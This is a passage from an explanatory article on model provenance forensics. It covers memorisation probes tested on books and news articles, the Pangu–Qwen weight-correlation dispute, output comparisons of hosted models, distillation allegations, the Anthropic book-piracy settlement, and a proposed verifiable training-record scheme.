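The name version flagged 75% of the passages from well-known books. Of all the passages it flagged, 82% came from those books and the rest from books published in 2023, after GPT-4's training data ended. Asking GPT-4 to continue a passage gave figures of 64% and 57%. The 82% depends on the mix of passages, about half of which came from well-known books. The results imply a false positive rate of about 16%, so if only one candidate passage in ten had been in the training set, about a third of the flagged passages would be true members. The test set was BookMIA, and Das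 and colleagues' blind classifier could separate its two groups without querying a language model.

The method did worse on news. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* had submitted 100 articles that GPT-4 allegedly memorised. Ravichander and colleagues compared these with 100 CNN articles published after the model's training. By May 2024, GPT-4 no longer reproduced the *Times* articles exactly. The best version of the probes flagged 44 of the *Times* articles, but also about 24 of the CNN articles. Removing words that other small models could guess reduced these counts to 14 and 6.

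Some words that seem surprising are also easy to guess. In ARC, a school science benchmark, one question began "Which of these is produced during", and GPT-4 correctly filled in "photosynthesis". Anyone who has studied biology might do the same. The probes are therefore a good way to choose passages to investigate, but recovering a few words is far weaker evidence than recovering fifty consecutive tokens.

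### Pangu and Qwen

Public disputes about where a model came from have often relied on weaker tests than these. In July 2025, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, although Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) presented the evidence. It calculated the standard deviation of the weights in four attention matrices in every layer, which control how the model combines information from different tokens. It then measured how similarly these values rose and fell from layer to layer in the two models. The correlations for the four matrices were 0.87, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.97, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models compared were between 0.3 and 0.7.

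Another clue, reported by zhangxinyue (2025) in TMTPost, was the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code files.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The lab also said that it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). This could explain the copyright notice, which is evidence of shared code but not of shared weights.

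The correlation is harder to interpret because it has no known false positive rate. *Transformers Are Born Biased* applied the same measure to small models of one design that had started from different random weights, so none descended from another. The correlations were 0.913 and 0.916, nearly as high as the figure for Pangu, so a correlation above 0.9 can't establish descent on its own. This result doesn't explain away the similarity between Pangu and Qwen, however, because they came from different companies and had different structures, while the models in the paper were small and shared a design.

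HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub. Bin Adil and Aamir wrote in July 2026 that no neutral party had been able to rerun the analysis during the dispute. A test with a guaranteed false positive rate, such as Zhu and colleagues' comparison of neuron positions, would be more convincing, though someone would have to adapt it to Pangu's different layer structure.

### Disputes about hosted models and distillation

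When only a hosted service is available, an examiner must compare outputs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the probabilities of models' single-token answers. Writer, an AI company, markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but the distance between Palmyra's answers and those of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B was 0.141, almost the same as the median distance between two samples from the same model (0.140). This is strong evidence of a connection, but it doesn't show whether Writer serves Qwen's weights, a fine-tuned copy or something else. The method can also miss a real ancestor. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, gave answers closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's.

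Accusations of distillation are harder to test. In September 2026, three US security agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies had distilled American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026).

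Comparing weights can't detect distillation, and similar outputs may only reflect shared training data. More direct evidence would come from the American companies' logs of who sent which queries, or from the Chinese companies' own training records.

### Company records in court

Company records were also decisive in a lawsuit that book authors brought against Anthropic. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The authors had not claimed that its models gave users copies of their books. The important evidence showed which files the company had downloaded and kept, which nobody could have learned by testing the model.

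A download record shows that a company had a copy of a book, but not necessarily that it trained a particular model on it. Extracting the book's text from a model shows that the model contains it, but not where the company got it. Extraction matters if a court has to decide whether the model itself is an unlawful copy. Cooper and colleagues argue that whether a model contains the text will differ from book to book, which makes it hard for all authors to bring that claim as a class.

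### Records that a trainer could supply

A cooperating maker could make most of this detective work unnecessary. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, propose a record that a maker creates during training and that others can check later without repeating the whole run:

1. At each training step, a program computes a hash (a short code that changes if the data changes) of the batch of training data.
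2. It also computes a compressed summary of the weights before and after the step.
3. It signs these and adds them to a chain in which each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can alter an earlier entry unnoticed.
4. It replays some steps, chosen at random, to check that the recorded data really produces the recorded change in weights.
5. A verifier checks the chain and confirms that it ends at the released model.

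The replays are much more likely to catch large-scale cheating than a single false step. If the program replays 1% of steps, it has a 99% chance of missing a lone false step, but only about a 5% chance of missing all 300 if there are 300. The weight summaries add protection, because a small change to the weights between steps would almost certainly change the summaries.

The record can also provide evidence that the maker did not use particular data, which no test on a finished model can do reliably. If the maker releases the weights but keeps the training data secret, a verifier can still check that the data did not include a benchmark's questions. Checking the full list of training data requires the maker to disclose that data.

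Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On the largest, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The fast version assumes that the maker can't tamper with the program that signs the record, although that program runs on the maker's own computers. A hash also matches only identical text, so a paraphrased benchmark question could go unnoticed. If the run started from an existing model, the record wouldn't cover that model's training data unless that model had its own record.

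The maker has to create the record during training. The engineer's downloaded model doesn't have one, and its maker could produce one now only by repeating the training.
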